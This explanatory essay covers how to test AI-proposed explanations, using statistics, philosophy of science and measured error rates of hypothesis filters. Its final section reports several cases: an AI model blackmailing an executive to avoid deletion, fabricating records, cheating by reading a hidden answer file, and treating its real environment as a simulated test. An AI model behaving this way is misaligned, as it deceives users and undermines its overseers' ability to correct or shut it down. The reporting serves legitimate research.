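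E-values can be multiplied only if the tests are independent or each is valid given the results of the earlier ones. If the engineers get their three p-values from three analyses of the same server log, Vovk and Wang's general rule is to average the e-values, which here gives 3.2, far below 20. The choice of κ also must not depend on the p-value. Picking the most favourable κ after seeing a p-value of 0.01 would give 8.0 instead of 5.0, but 8.0 would not be a valid e-value.

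### Error rates, power and human experts

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. POPPER ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could run at most three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on the gene sets. In the table, the first figure is the share of false hypotheses accepted and the second is the power. The target for the first figure was 10%.

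| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without relevance check | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| General-purpose coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

POPPER came close to its target in every case, and the 10.3% is within the variation between runs. The relevance check mattered most for the gene hypotheses. Without it, POPPER accepted about a third of the false ones, because an irrelevant test can produce a small p-value for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

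These error rates are weaker evidence about performance on real data than they seem. Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the datasets. Shuffling breaks both the link between a gene and a trait and the links that come from shared causes, so the experiment tests how well POPPER resists chance associations. In unshuffled data, two genes may be active in the same tissues because a third gene controls both, and a test could easily indicate, wrongly, that one gene regulates the other.

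The guarantee also depends on the quality of the p-values. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. In one failure, the plan was to test whether genetic variants near another gene, RAB39A, affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked at variants that affect the activity of RAB39A itself in one type of white blood cell. It obtained a tiny p-value for a different question, and POPPER accepted the false hypothesis.

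Newer models still make statistical mistakes. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces a collection of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks on real scientific data. In one example from the paper, GPT-5.4 identified outliers in a dataset but used ordinary linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery.

Huang and colleagues also gave nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians two interleukin-2 hypotheses each; half of the 18 were true. POPPER worked 9.7 times faster than these scientists did and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Error rate and power did not differ significantly, but the sample is too small to show that POPPER and the scientists perform equally well, since a single mistake on the nine false hypotheses changes the error rate by 11 percentage points.

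Fa and Culjak object that POPPER only reanalyses existing data. They argue that only experiments and similar interventions designed to distinguish between possible explanations can rule any of them out. This goes a little too far, since the servers that had not received the release provided evidence against it as the explanation without anybody intervening. But those servers might differ from the others in some way, for example if the shop always updates its busiest servers first. Choosing at random which servers receive a release would remove that doubt, which further analysis of the old logs could not do.

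### Missing the threshold is not a refutation

Huang and colleagues call a hypothesis that fails to reach the threshold "unvalidated", but they instruct the language model that writes POPPER's final summary to give the conclusion as "False". With a power of 58% on the interleukin-2 set, 42% of the true hypotheses would be labelled "False".

Missing the threshold is only weak evidence against a hypothesis. A miss has a probability of 42% if the hypothesis is true and about 92% if it is false, for a likelihood ratio of 0.46. By Bayes' rule, a miss would lower a hypothesis's probability from 50% to 31%. Reaching the threshold is stronger evidence in the hypothesis's favor, with a likelihood ratio of about 7, but Huang and colleagues caution against treating every accepted hypothesis as a true discovery. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a related approach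 to limit the share of false findings among many.

Refuting a candidate requires a lower threshold as well as an upper one. Abraham Wald's sequential test from 1945 has both. In its simplest form, one multiplies likelihood ratios, accepts the candidate if the product is large enough, drops it if the product is small enough, and otherwise continues testing. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) contrasts this with one-sided tests like POPPER's, which never accept the null hypothesis. Suppose the engineers tolerate a 5% chance of accepting a false candidate and a 10% chance of dropping a true one. Wald's approximate limits are then 0.90/0.05 = 18 for accepting and 0.10/0.95 = 0.105 for dropping.

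The shop's evidence so far is the slow checkout page, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the untouched servers, with a ratio of 1/10. The product is 0.3, so under these limits the engineers would have to keep testing. The probability is only 7% in large part because the prior was low. Suppose the engineers undo the release everywhere for ten minutes and the shop stays slow. If that result has a probability of 10% when the release is faulty and 80% when it is not, the product falls to 0.0375, and they can dismiss the release on the evidence.

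Wald's test requires knowing how probable each result would be if the candidate were true. That is hard for a vague claim such as "this gene regulates interleukin-2", because the effect could be any size. Huang and colleagues asked a language model to estimate the likelihood ratios. With those estimates, false acceptance rates ranged from 1.6% to 18%, against the target of 10%.

### When an assumption is at fault

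A prediction can clearly fail even when the candidate explanation is true. The engineers predicted that the untouched servers would be fast, based on the explanation that the release caused the slowdown. But the prediction also depended on several assumptions, including that the updated servers could not slow down the others and that the list of updated servers was correct. Its failure shows only that the explanation or at least one of the assumptions is false.

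Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* discusses it as "holist underdetermination". Quine claimed that one can hold on to any theory "come what may" by changing other beliefs. Laudan disputes this in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, arguing that being able to save a theory this way does not make it reasonable to do so.

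Probability gives a rough way to decide how much a failed prediction should count against the explanation and how much against the assumptions behind the test. Suppose the 5% in the original calculation is the chance that all the servers share something the release could clog, such as a database, so that a faulty release would slow the untouched servers too. When the untouched servers turn out to be slow, the probability of a faulty release falls from 43% to 7%, while the probability of a shared bottleneck rises from 5% to about 12%. The result counts mostly against the faulty release because the assumption that the servers shared no bottleneck was much safer. If the engineers had put the chance of a shared bottleneck at 50%, the result would have been equally probable with or without a faulty release, and they would have learned nothing about whether the release was faulty.

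Blaming an assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to the predicted position. Le Verrier later blamed an unknown planet for a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit too, but nobody confirmed that it existed, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it.

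Astronomers could look for both planets. The FBI's fingerprint examiners also blamed an assumption when part of the Madrid print didn't match Brandon Mayfield's. They said that part came from a separate touch, but they had little evidence of one. In the shop's case, anyone who defends the release explanation by saying the database was clogged should check the database's load. Better still, the engineers could list their assumptions before the test and check the doubtful ones first.

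### The best of a bad lot

Ruling out every other candidate on a list doesn't prove the one that remains, because the real cause may not be on the list. Suppose the engineers thought there was a 20% chance that the release had slowed the shop, 20% that a database backup had, 30% that heavy traffic had, and 30% that the cause was something not on their list. If their tests rule out the release and the backup and don't bear on the rest, the probability for traffic rises to 50%. It would reach 100% only if they had assumed that the list was complete.

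This is van Fraassen's bad-lot objection. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen, argue that the objection would stand even if the best explanation were generally true, since people would still need a reason to think they had thought of that explanation.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that such a reason is often missing. Scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory without conceiving of alternatives that the same evidence supported about as well and that later scientists accepted. He calls these unconceived alternatives, and they threaten any argument by elimination. Critics reply that his historical cases don't show that scientists generally overlook the relevant alternatives. His argument also seems weaker for web servers than for fundamental physics, because engineers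 have diagnosed many thousands of slowdowns and know the usual causes.

*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (Dellsén, 2017) distinguishes replies that revise inference to the best explanation from replies that defend it as it stands. One of Peter Lipton's two replies of the second kind is that scientists can always compare a theory with its denial, and one of the two must be true. This works in principle, but "the release is not at fault" predicts nothing definite about the untouched servers. To say how probable their slowness would be, the engineers have to consider the other possible causes, including any they haven't thought of.

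Lipton's other reply assumes that scientists are good at ranking theories. Their rankings depend on background theories, so those theories must be roughly true. But scientists arrived at the background theories by ranking earlier candidates, so the truth, or something close to it, must have been among those candidates. This argument has some force for an experienced engineer with a record of correct diagnoses, but little for the shop's assistant, whose background knowledge comes from incident reports that exaggerate the role of releases. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds Lipton's replies unconvincing. He rejects van Fraassen's objection because, he argues, the justification for believing an explanation does not depend on comparing it with rivals.

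Another defence is that every form of inference gives poor results when the starting material is poor. That may mean the objection is no reason to reject this form in particular, but the engineers would still not know whether their list contains the cause.

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, revises the rule instead. Before inferring the best explanation, a person must have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, so the inference comes relatively late in an inquiry. This is the most practical of the replies. At the shop, it would mean checking the disks, network, database and payment provider before blaming the traffic. An assistant whose records never mention disks can't meet this requirement alone, but an engineer with a checklist might. The requirement covers only easily available causes, so a novel one could still be missed.

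A bad lot, meaning a list of candidates that omits the real cause, undermines acceptances more than dismissals. Even if the engineers have no idea what the real cause is, they can dismiss the release because servers that never received it are also slow and the shop stays slow without it. But they would be wrong to then accept whatever candidate is left.

*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) addresses the same problem in automated science, where a system may need experiments that lead it beyond its initial hypotheses. One warning sign is a result that is very improbable under every candidate. Suppose the engineers check whether the slowdown eases when visitor numbers fall, and it gets worse. If this result has a probability of 1% under the traffic explanation and 0.01% under the only other remaining candidate, the likelihood ratio is 100 in favour of traffic. A system that only compares its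 candidates would count this as strong support for traffic, but the engineers should look for a new explanation.

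## How well do filters work when they are measured?

An assistant that writes a hundred explanations a day will produce more than the web shop's engineers can test by hand, so they will want an automatic filter. To judge it, they need to know both the share of false explanations it accepts and the share of true ones it rejects. One rate is not enough, because a filter can avoid accepting false explanations by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting true ones by accepting everything. Studies often measure only one of the two. Many report precision, the share of accepted explanations that are true, which depends on both the filter and how many of the candidates were true to begin with.

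### Judging an explanation by its form

The simplest filters use only the explanation itself. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes one such filter, IBE-Eval. Each test question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects, one of which is right. A language model writes an explanation for each option as a series of if-then steps, and IBE-Eval picks the option with the better explanation.

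IBE-Eval scores each explanation on four properties. For consistency, GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into a logic program, and a solver tries to derive the conclusion from the premise. For parsimony, IBE-Eval counts the steps in that derivation and the nouns in the explanation that are not in the question. For coherence, another model rates how strongly each "if" clause supports its "then" clause. The last property is uncertainty, which counts against an explanation because words such as "probably" may be a sign that it is weak. A regression fitted to a small set of examples combines the scores.

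IBE-Eval chose correctly in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the questions and on the model that wrote the explanations. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, chose correctly in 43% to 63% of cases, and people in 90% to 100%. Since exactly one option is right, every wrong choice both accepts a false explanation and dismisses a true one, so each error rate is at least 23%. The engineers have no guarantee that the assistant's list includes the real cause, and IBE-Eval will pick an explanation even if it doesn't.

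Consistency alone was nearly useless, at 51% to 55%, because the models could build a valid argument for the wrong answer almost as easily as for the right one. Hedging was a better signal, at 56% to 70%, but a filter that relies on it partly measures how confident the model sounds, and a spurious association can make a model sound very confident.

The explanations came from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, and newer models may hedge differently. Later work focuses on the content of an explanation instead of its form, and a program can compare that content with published knowledge or data.

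### Checking against published knowledge

Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, built a filter of this sort for biomedicine, called KnowHD. It splits a hypothesis and the reasoning behind it into single claims. For each claim it retrieves related papers and entries from a database of known relations, and a language model judges whether this material supports the claim. The score is

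groundedness = supported claims / all claims.

Xiong and colleagues' test, TruthHypo, has 2,024 questions about pairs such as a chemical and a gene. The model has to predict whether the two have a positive relation, a negative one or none. The correct relations come from papers published from 2024 on, while KnowHD's sources stop before 2023. Xiong and colleagues kept only relations that several papers had reported, and removed any pair with an earlier known relation.

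GPT-4o-mini answered 61.0% of the questions about chemicals and genes correctly when it could draw on papers and the database. Among its answers with a groundedness above 80%, 72.8% were correct. Filtering by groundedness was therefore useful, but 27% of the answers that passed were still wrong, which leaves many errors for the laboratory to find. The benefit was smaller when Xiong and colleagues generated five answers to each question and kept the best-grounded one. Across all three types of pair, 63.4% of the answers chosen this way were correct, compared with 60.5% for a majority vote. The majority vote did better when the model relied on its memory alone.

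They also formed 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses, with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis in each. Two experts judged which was more likely to be true and chose the well-grounded one 59% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.027 is what 108 independent observations would give, but there were only 54 pairs. With 54 pairs, a split of 32 to 22 or better would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

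Such a filter must, to some extent, penalise true hypotheses for being new. In TruthHypo, KnowHD's sources contain no relation between the two members of a newly discovered pair, so the conclusion should count as unsupported and the score has to come from the steps that lead up to it. If a hypothesis consists of five claims and only the conclusion is new, its groundedness is 80%, just outside the group that did best. With three claims, it is 67%.

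A filter like KnowHD favours new combinations of accepted facts over ideas that need new facts. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis would probably have scored well, because every link in it was already in print. Semmelweis's explanation of childbed fever would have scored badly in his day, because the medical literature supported neither the conclusion nor the mechanism.

The published accuracy figures don't show how many correct hypotheses score below 80%, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose half of the hypotheses about chemicals and genes score above 80%. Out of every hundred hypotheses, the filter would then keep 36 correct ones and dismiss 25 correct ones, or about 40% of all the correct ones. Nearly half of the hypotheses it dismissed would be correct. Some of the apparent errors may not be errors, because "no relation" in TruthHypo means that the database has none, and somebody may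 yet discover one.

### Testing hypotheses on data

A filter that tests hypotheses on data can also test unpublished ones. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces HypAgent, which receives a large table and one outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, and has to work out what affects that outcome. POPPER instead starts from a hypothesis that the user supplies.

Real data don't come with a list of true causes, so the researchers generated 15 artificial datasets, each with 53 to 65 variables and between 1 million and 10 million rows, and planted 351 causal hypotheses in them. One such hypothesis might be that customers become six percentage points more likely to leave once their last purchase is over 47 days old. The datasets also contain decoys, variables that correlate with a real cause through a shared origin but have no effect of their own.

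In each round of HypAgent, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes six lines of investigation, and the program tests each on 1,000 rows to measure how much of the remaining variation in the outcome it explains. HypAgent drops any that explain less than 2% and refines the best of the rest on the full table, looking for thresholds, conditions and the size of the effect. It accepts the resulting hypothesis if the predicted direction of the effect matches the data and the effect still exceeds two percentage points after adjustment for the 12 variables most closely correlated with the proposed cause. It then subtracts whatever the accepted hypotheses explain, so the next round looks for something else.

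A separate evaluator checks a claim by changing the relevant variable in the hidden causal model and measuring how the outcome responds. The claim has to be right about the form, direction and conditions of the effect, and within 10% of its size.

| Method | Precision | Share of planted hypotheses found |
|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| HypAgent without refinement | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0.31 | 0.39 |
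| Language model that can't run analyses | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Ranking variables by correlation | 0.00 | 0.01 |

HypAgent found 179 of the 351 planted hypotheses, but its precision was 0.47, so more than half of its claims were false. It made about 26 refinement attempts per dataset, or 395 in total, and each could produce at most one claim. If the precision is pooled across all datasets, HypAgent must have made at least about 380 claims to find 179 planted hypotheses. About 200 of its claims would then be false, and its own acceptance rules would have rejected hardly any of the hypotheses that reached them.

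Ranking by correlation did so badly partly because a correlation doesn't give the threshold, the conditions or the size of the effect. HypAgent often had trouble with these too. Of the 172 hypotheses it missed, it missed a variable in 53. In the other 119, it had found a relevant variable but got the form of the effect wrong (87 cases) or the size wrong (32 cases).

If HypAgent claims that discounts keep all customers loyal when they only work on new ones, the error can count twice, because HypAgent has accepted a false hypothesis and missed the true one. The rule about size is also strict, so a claim of six percentage points fails if the true effect is seven, even though a shop owner might be happy with that estimate.

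The artificial data may also have made the task easier in one respect. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms to plant and made the final decision on whether a claim matched one. HypAgent runs on a related model, which may find such mechanisms easier to guess than those in real data.

### Do models propose every explanation that fits?

No filter can rescue a true explanation that the system never proposes. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with puzzles small enough for a program to list every explanation that fits the observations. In one type of puzzle, the model is given which parts of a network respond when one part is disturbed, and it proposes causal diagrams that would produce those responses. Chen and colleagues recorded the share of proposals that fit the observations (validity) and the share of all fitting explanations that the model found (recovery).

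The strongest models solved small causal puzzles almost perfectly, so Chen and colleagues gave three of them larger puzzles and as many attempts as there were explanations to find. Every explanation the models proposed fit the observations, but many repeated earlier ones.

| Model | Recovery, 160 causal diagrams | Recovery, 125 block structures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% |
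| Grok-4 | 57.7% | 79.2% |

If there are M explanations and a model proposes explanation h with probability p(h) on each attempt, the expected recovery after N independent attempts is

(1/M) Σₕ [1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ].

For 160 equally likely explanations and 160 attempts, the formula gives 63%. Most of the results in the table are therefore a little better than drawing explanations at random with replacement. But the prompts included the earlier proposals, which should have made repeats easy to avoid. By the same formula, an explanation that a model proposes once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 2% chance of appearing in 160, which is why rare explanations go missing.

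Models tend to miss the more complex explanations. In puzzles about genes, seven models had to propose logical formulas, and none recovered any from the more complex group. When Chen and colleagues asked for each level of complexity in turn, Grok-4 recovered 17% of the complex formulas, but GPT-5's overall recovery fell. Tripling the number of attempts didn't reliably improve recovery.

Suppose a model proposes 71% of the explanations that fit, and a filter then passes 80% of the true candidates it receives. If each fitting explanation is equally likely to be the true one, the true explanation is both proposed and passed only 57% of the time. A study that measured the filter alone would report a false dismissal rate of 20%, less than half of the 43% lost across both steps. A preference for simple explanations does less harm where the true explanation tends to be simple, as it may be for most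 slowdowns at a web shop.

### Finding counterexamples

In programming and mathematics, a single counterexample can disprove a claim. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to the contest site Codeforces. A model received a problem and an incorrect program, and had to produce a valid input for which the program gives the wrong answer. The result is easy to check by running the program and a correct one on the same input and comparing the outputs.

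Finding such an input was hard. The best model, o3-mini, succeeded for 8.9% of the programs, although, judging by its contest rating, it could solve nearly half of the problems itself. Even when it could see a correct solution, it succeeded for only 9.3%. DeepSeek-V3 reached the highest rate, 15.1%, when it wrote programs to search for inputs at random and could check each one against the correct solution.

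This method practically never rejects a correct program, because no valid input makes a correct program fail, but it lets through 91% of the incorrect ones. If half the programs are incorrect, one that passes the filter has a 52% chance of being correct, so passing is very weak evidence of correctness. The programs were hard cases, however, because Sinha and colleagues removed those that random inputs could break within a minute and prioritized those that had passed all of the contest's original tests. Models would presumably catch a larger share of everyday mistakes.

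The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, and AI systems have since contributed to disproofs of open mathematical conjectures. *OEIS Open* (2026) cites OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists several other disproofs, including one of a 1979 conjecture in combinatorics, but warns that such results may contain errors or repeat earlier work. Some of these achievements are far more impressive than breaking a contest program. But lists of successes leave out failed attempts, so they don't provide a success rate to compare with the 9%.

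### The Erdős problems

One project did publish its failures. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom's online database listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia includes a verifier that reads proofs written in ordinary language and selects responses that might be correct. Mathematicians then examined the selected responses.

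| Stage | Responses left | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Passed the automatic verifier | 212 | 488 |
| Clear enough to grade | 200 | 12 |
| Mathematically correct | 63 | 137 |
| Answered the intended question | 13 | 50 |
| Apparently new | 5 | 8 |

More than two thirds of the graded responses that had passed the verifier were fundamentally flawed. Still, the project would not have been feasible without the verifier, which cut the mathematicians' reading by 70%. The counts cover only the responses that passed, so the rate of false rejections is unknown. If 2% of the 488 rejected responses were correct, the verifier discarded about ten correct answers, nearly as many as the 13 that made it through the whole process.

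The 50 responses that failed to answer the intended question were correct answers to a different one. Aletheia did not have the database's definitions and often interpreted a technical term in another legitimate sense. In other cases, the problem was miscopied in the database, or Erdős had left something out. For problem 75, Aletheia solved a non-trivial problem exactly as Erdős had stated it in a paper, but outside experts pointed out that this statement was flawed.

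A stricter check of the proofs would not have caught these 50. One such check uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Translating the responses into Lean could have exposed the 137 flawed ones, but the 50 would have passed because their mathematics was sound. Translation is also difficult, since only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean.

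The mathematicians spent the most time checking whether solutions already existed and whether they addressed the intended problem. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as they and outside experts found earlier work. For problem 397, Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and other AI systems later found the same one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

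Such surprises are less strange given what "open" means in the database. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore cautions against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and the 700 include problems that somebody had already solved. Feng and colleagues think that none of the five new solutions would deserve a research paper on its own.

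### Where a check is cheap and decisive

The table sets the measured errors side by side. For Aletheia's verifier, "false" means mathematically flawed.

| Filter | What it checks | False among accepted | True candidates lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBE-Eval | Wording and logic | 23–30% | 23–30% |
| KnowHD, score above 80% | Published knowledge | 27% | Unknown |
| HypAgent | Data | 53% | 49% |
| Aletheia's verifier | Steps of a proof | 68.5% | Unknown |

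These figures don't show which filter is better, because the tasks were so different. IBE-Eval chose between two options, one of which was always right, while HypAgent had to find its own candidates among dozens of variables and describe each effect precisely. In practice, it matters more how much work it takes to check whether an explanation that passes a filter is true.

Checking a contest program takes a few seconds of computing time, and one wrong output is enough to reject it. A Lean proof can be checked almost as quickly once it exists, though an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. The mathematicians in the Erdős project had no such quick check and had to go through 212 responses to get five new solutions, or about 42 responses per solution.

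HypAgent's claims were easy to check only because the data were artificial and the evaluator could change any variable. To confirm that a discount reduces the share of customers who leave from 20% to 18%, a real company would need about 6,000 customers with the discount and 6,000 without, for a test with a 5% false-acceptance rate and 80% power. It would then have to wait to see who leaves. Testing in medicine is slower still, and even the small trial of fish oil appeared three years after Swanson's paper.

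The shop's engineers can undo a release for ten minutes and see whether the site recovers. With a check like that, they can tolerate many bad guesses about releases from the assistant. But if it suggests that two years of growth have gradually slowed the database, a direct test could take weeks, and the engineers will have to rely more on whether the explanation is well argued or agrees with what they already know. IBE-Eval and KnowHD, which check these things, accepted a false candidate about a quarter of the time.

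## How can a wrong picture of the environment survive contrary evidence?

Suppose the web shop keeps a test copy of its site, with made-up customers and orders, where the engineers can break things without harm. They connect their AI assistant to the live site, but the assistant mistakes it for the test copy. Customers' complaints look like sample text to it, and undoing a release seems safe. The filters described so far depend on the system reading the evidence correctly, which this assistant can't do.

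Real orders won't correct the mistake if the prior is too extreme, if the true picture is missing from the list, or if the system interprets every observation in a way that keeps the likelihood ratio at 1. Otherwise, by Bayes' rule, enough evidence should overturn the false belief.

### Extreme priors

If the assistant gives "live site" a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

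A system that considers only "test copy" and "training exercise" gives "live site" a prior of zero by leaving it out, though programmers rarely enter a zero on purpose.

Evidence can overcome a very small prior, but it takes a lot. If the probability of "live site" starts at one in a million and each observation favours it by 10 to 1, the assistant needs six observations to reach about 50% and eight to reach 99%. This assumes the observations are independent, and eight orders from the same data feed would not be.

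An extreme prior can be reasonable. An engineer whose dashboard shows that the shop sold a million pianos this morning should suspect the dashboard. An extreme prior becomes a problem when it comes from the wrong set of cases. If developers trained the assistant in a million sessions on test copies, "this is a test copy" was right every time during training, but it is a poor guess afterwards because they trained the assistant for use on the live site.

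### The least bad false hypothesis

Misspecification means that none of the hypotheses a system considers is true. It is the statistical version of van Fraassen's bad lot. The probabilities of these hypotheses must still add up to 1, so the system has to assign them to false hypotheses.

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where they go. Under fairly general conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

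D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x)),

where p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives exactly the right probabilities, and positive otherwise.

This follows from Bayes' rule. Each observation x multiplies the odds of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 by q₁(x)/q₂(x). Over many independent observations, the average logarithm of this ratio approaches D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁). After n observations, the odds are therefore roughly

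prior odds × exp(n × [D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁)]),

so even a slight advantage for one false hypothesis grows exponentially.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a system considers only two possibilities, 50% and 80%. The divergences are 0.020 for the first and 0.105 for the second. If the system starts at even odds and 100 tosses produce 60 heads, it will put the odds that the coin is fair at about 4,700 to 1. If 1,000 tosses produce 600 heads, the odds in favor of a fair coin become a 37-digit number to 1. Yet the probability that a fair coin would land heads at least 600 times in 1,000 tosses is less than one in a billion. The system becomes more certain that the coin is fair as evidence against this accumulates, because it compares 50% only with 80%, which fits the tosses even less well.

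The result can also depend on luck. Suppose the coin is fair and the system considers only two chances of heads, 25% and 75%, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for 75% by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 93% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten, which gives odds of at least 59,049 to 1 for one of the false hypotheses. With more tosses, the system may become just as sure of the other one.

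A false hypothesis can still be useful. Someone who bets small sums on the 60% coin will lose little by treating it as fair. The assistant's picture may also give accurate predictions of page layouts and response times, since the test copy resembles the live site in both. But deleting an order has different effects on the two sites, and the assistant can't learn this from response times.

### When a hypothesis absorbs everything

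A system can keep a false picture even if the true one is on its list with a reasonable prior. Suppose the assistant starts at 99 to 1 that the site is simulated. Then a bank confirms a payment, which is 1,000 times more probable on a real site than on a simulated one. The odds for "real" become

1/99 × 1,000 ≈ 10.1,

which is a probability of 91%. But suppose the assistant decides that a good simulation would show a confirmation from the bank too. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and "real" stays at 1%. The assistant can interpret the next thousand payments in the same way.

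This interpretation is legitimate if the observation was beforehand just as likely in a simulation as in a real environment. For example, if the engineers copy yesterday's orders into the test database every night, real customers' names are just as likely to appear there as on the live site. The names are then no evidence either way, so the assistant is right to stay at 1%.

The assistant cannot justifiably change its hypothesis from "a simulation" to "a good simulation" after seeing the payment and keep the 99%. Suppose it had thought that only one simulation in 1,000 would include a convincing bank. The probabilities would be as follows.

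| | Before the payment | Could show the payment? | After the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live site | 1% | yes | 91% |
| Simulation with a convincing bank | 0.1% | yes | 9% |
| Any other simulation | 98.9% | no | 0% |

The good simulation was always possible, but it was initially ten times less probable than the live site. The assistant mistakenly gives this narrow hypothesis the prior probability of the broad one.

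The calculation depends on how many simulations include a convincing bank. If half of them did, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and the probability that the environment is real would rise only to 2%. A defender of the simulation hypothesis can fairly argue that test environments have become very realistic, but the engineers could check this by counting how many of theirs have ever shown a bank's confirmation.

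No observation can be evidence for or against a simulation that is perfect in every respect, so the assistant's 99% confidence that it is in one would rest entirely on its prior. It would still have reason to be careful. If deleting a table saves five minutes on a test copy but causes 100 hours of repairs on the live site, a 1% chance of being live means an expected loss of an hour, which outweighs the five minutes saved. Mistaking a real environment for a simulation matters most for systems that can act, such as the Claude models that called the real internet a simulation.

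### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model insisted that it was 2024 and repeatedly rejected his evidence, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It also reports that the model accused Karpathy of trickery. Once the model had access to current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

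Some doubt was reasonable, since anyone can type a false date. But the model should have started out considering it very improbable that it was still 2024, because developers release a model months after its training data end, and people then use it for months or years. It probably made this mistake because texts written in 2024 treat 2024 as the present, and it learned to do the same. It must have given a later date some probability, because access to current information was enough to change its answer. Its suspicion of trickery was also narrower than it looked, since the model didn't extend it to what it found online.

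A different form of the error appeared in February 2026, when a user published four examples of Gemini 3.0 Pro responding to ordinary questions about current affairs, such as who leads the US Department of War. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, Gemini treated recent news as satire, speculation or part of a simulated future. In one example, the prompt gave the current date as 12 February 2026, and Gemini took this as further evidence that somebody was testing it. If testers often invent dates, a date in the prompt might be weak evidence of the real date, but it makes a test more probable only if such dates are more common in tests than in ordinary use. Gemini gave no reason to think they are.

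The user reported that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. It could treat the news as fiction and still answer correctly within that fiction, so someone who read only the answers would not have noticed the problem.

Karpathy's conversation and these four examples are anecdotes. They show that the error happens, but nobody can estimate how often from them, because people publish such exchanges for being odd.

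Google DeepMind's interpretability team has tested the related question of how Gemini behaves when it concludes that a scenario is artificial. The team used 560 runs across three sets of scenarios. In one scenario, a clinic needs complete patient records for an audit, but some data are missing, and the model can either invent them or let the clinic fail. In another, the model must find a secret number from unreliable hints, but could cheat by opening the file that contains it. In a third, an executive is about to delete the model, and it could blackmail him over an affair. A second language model read Gemini's chain of thought and judged whether Gemini clearly treated the scenario as artificial.

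Gemini acted unethically almost as often in those runs as it did overall. It did so less often than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. In one blackmail run, it described the prompt as an AI safety sandbox and sent the threatening email anyway.

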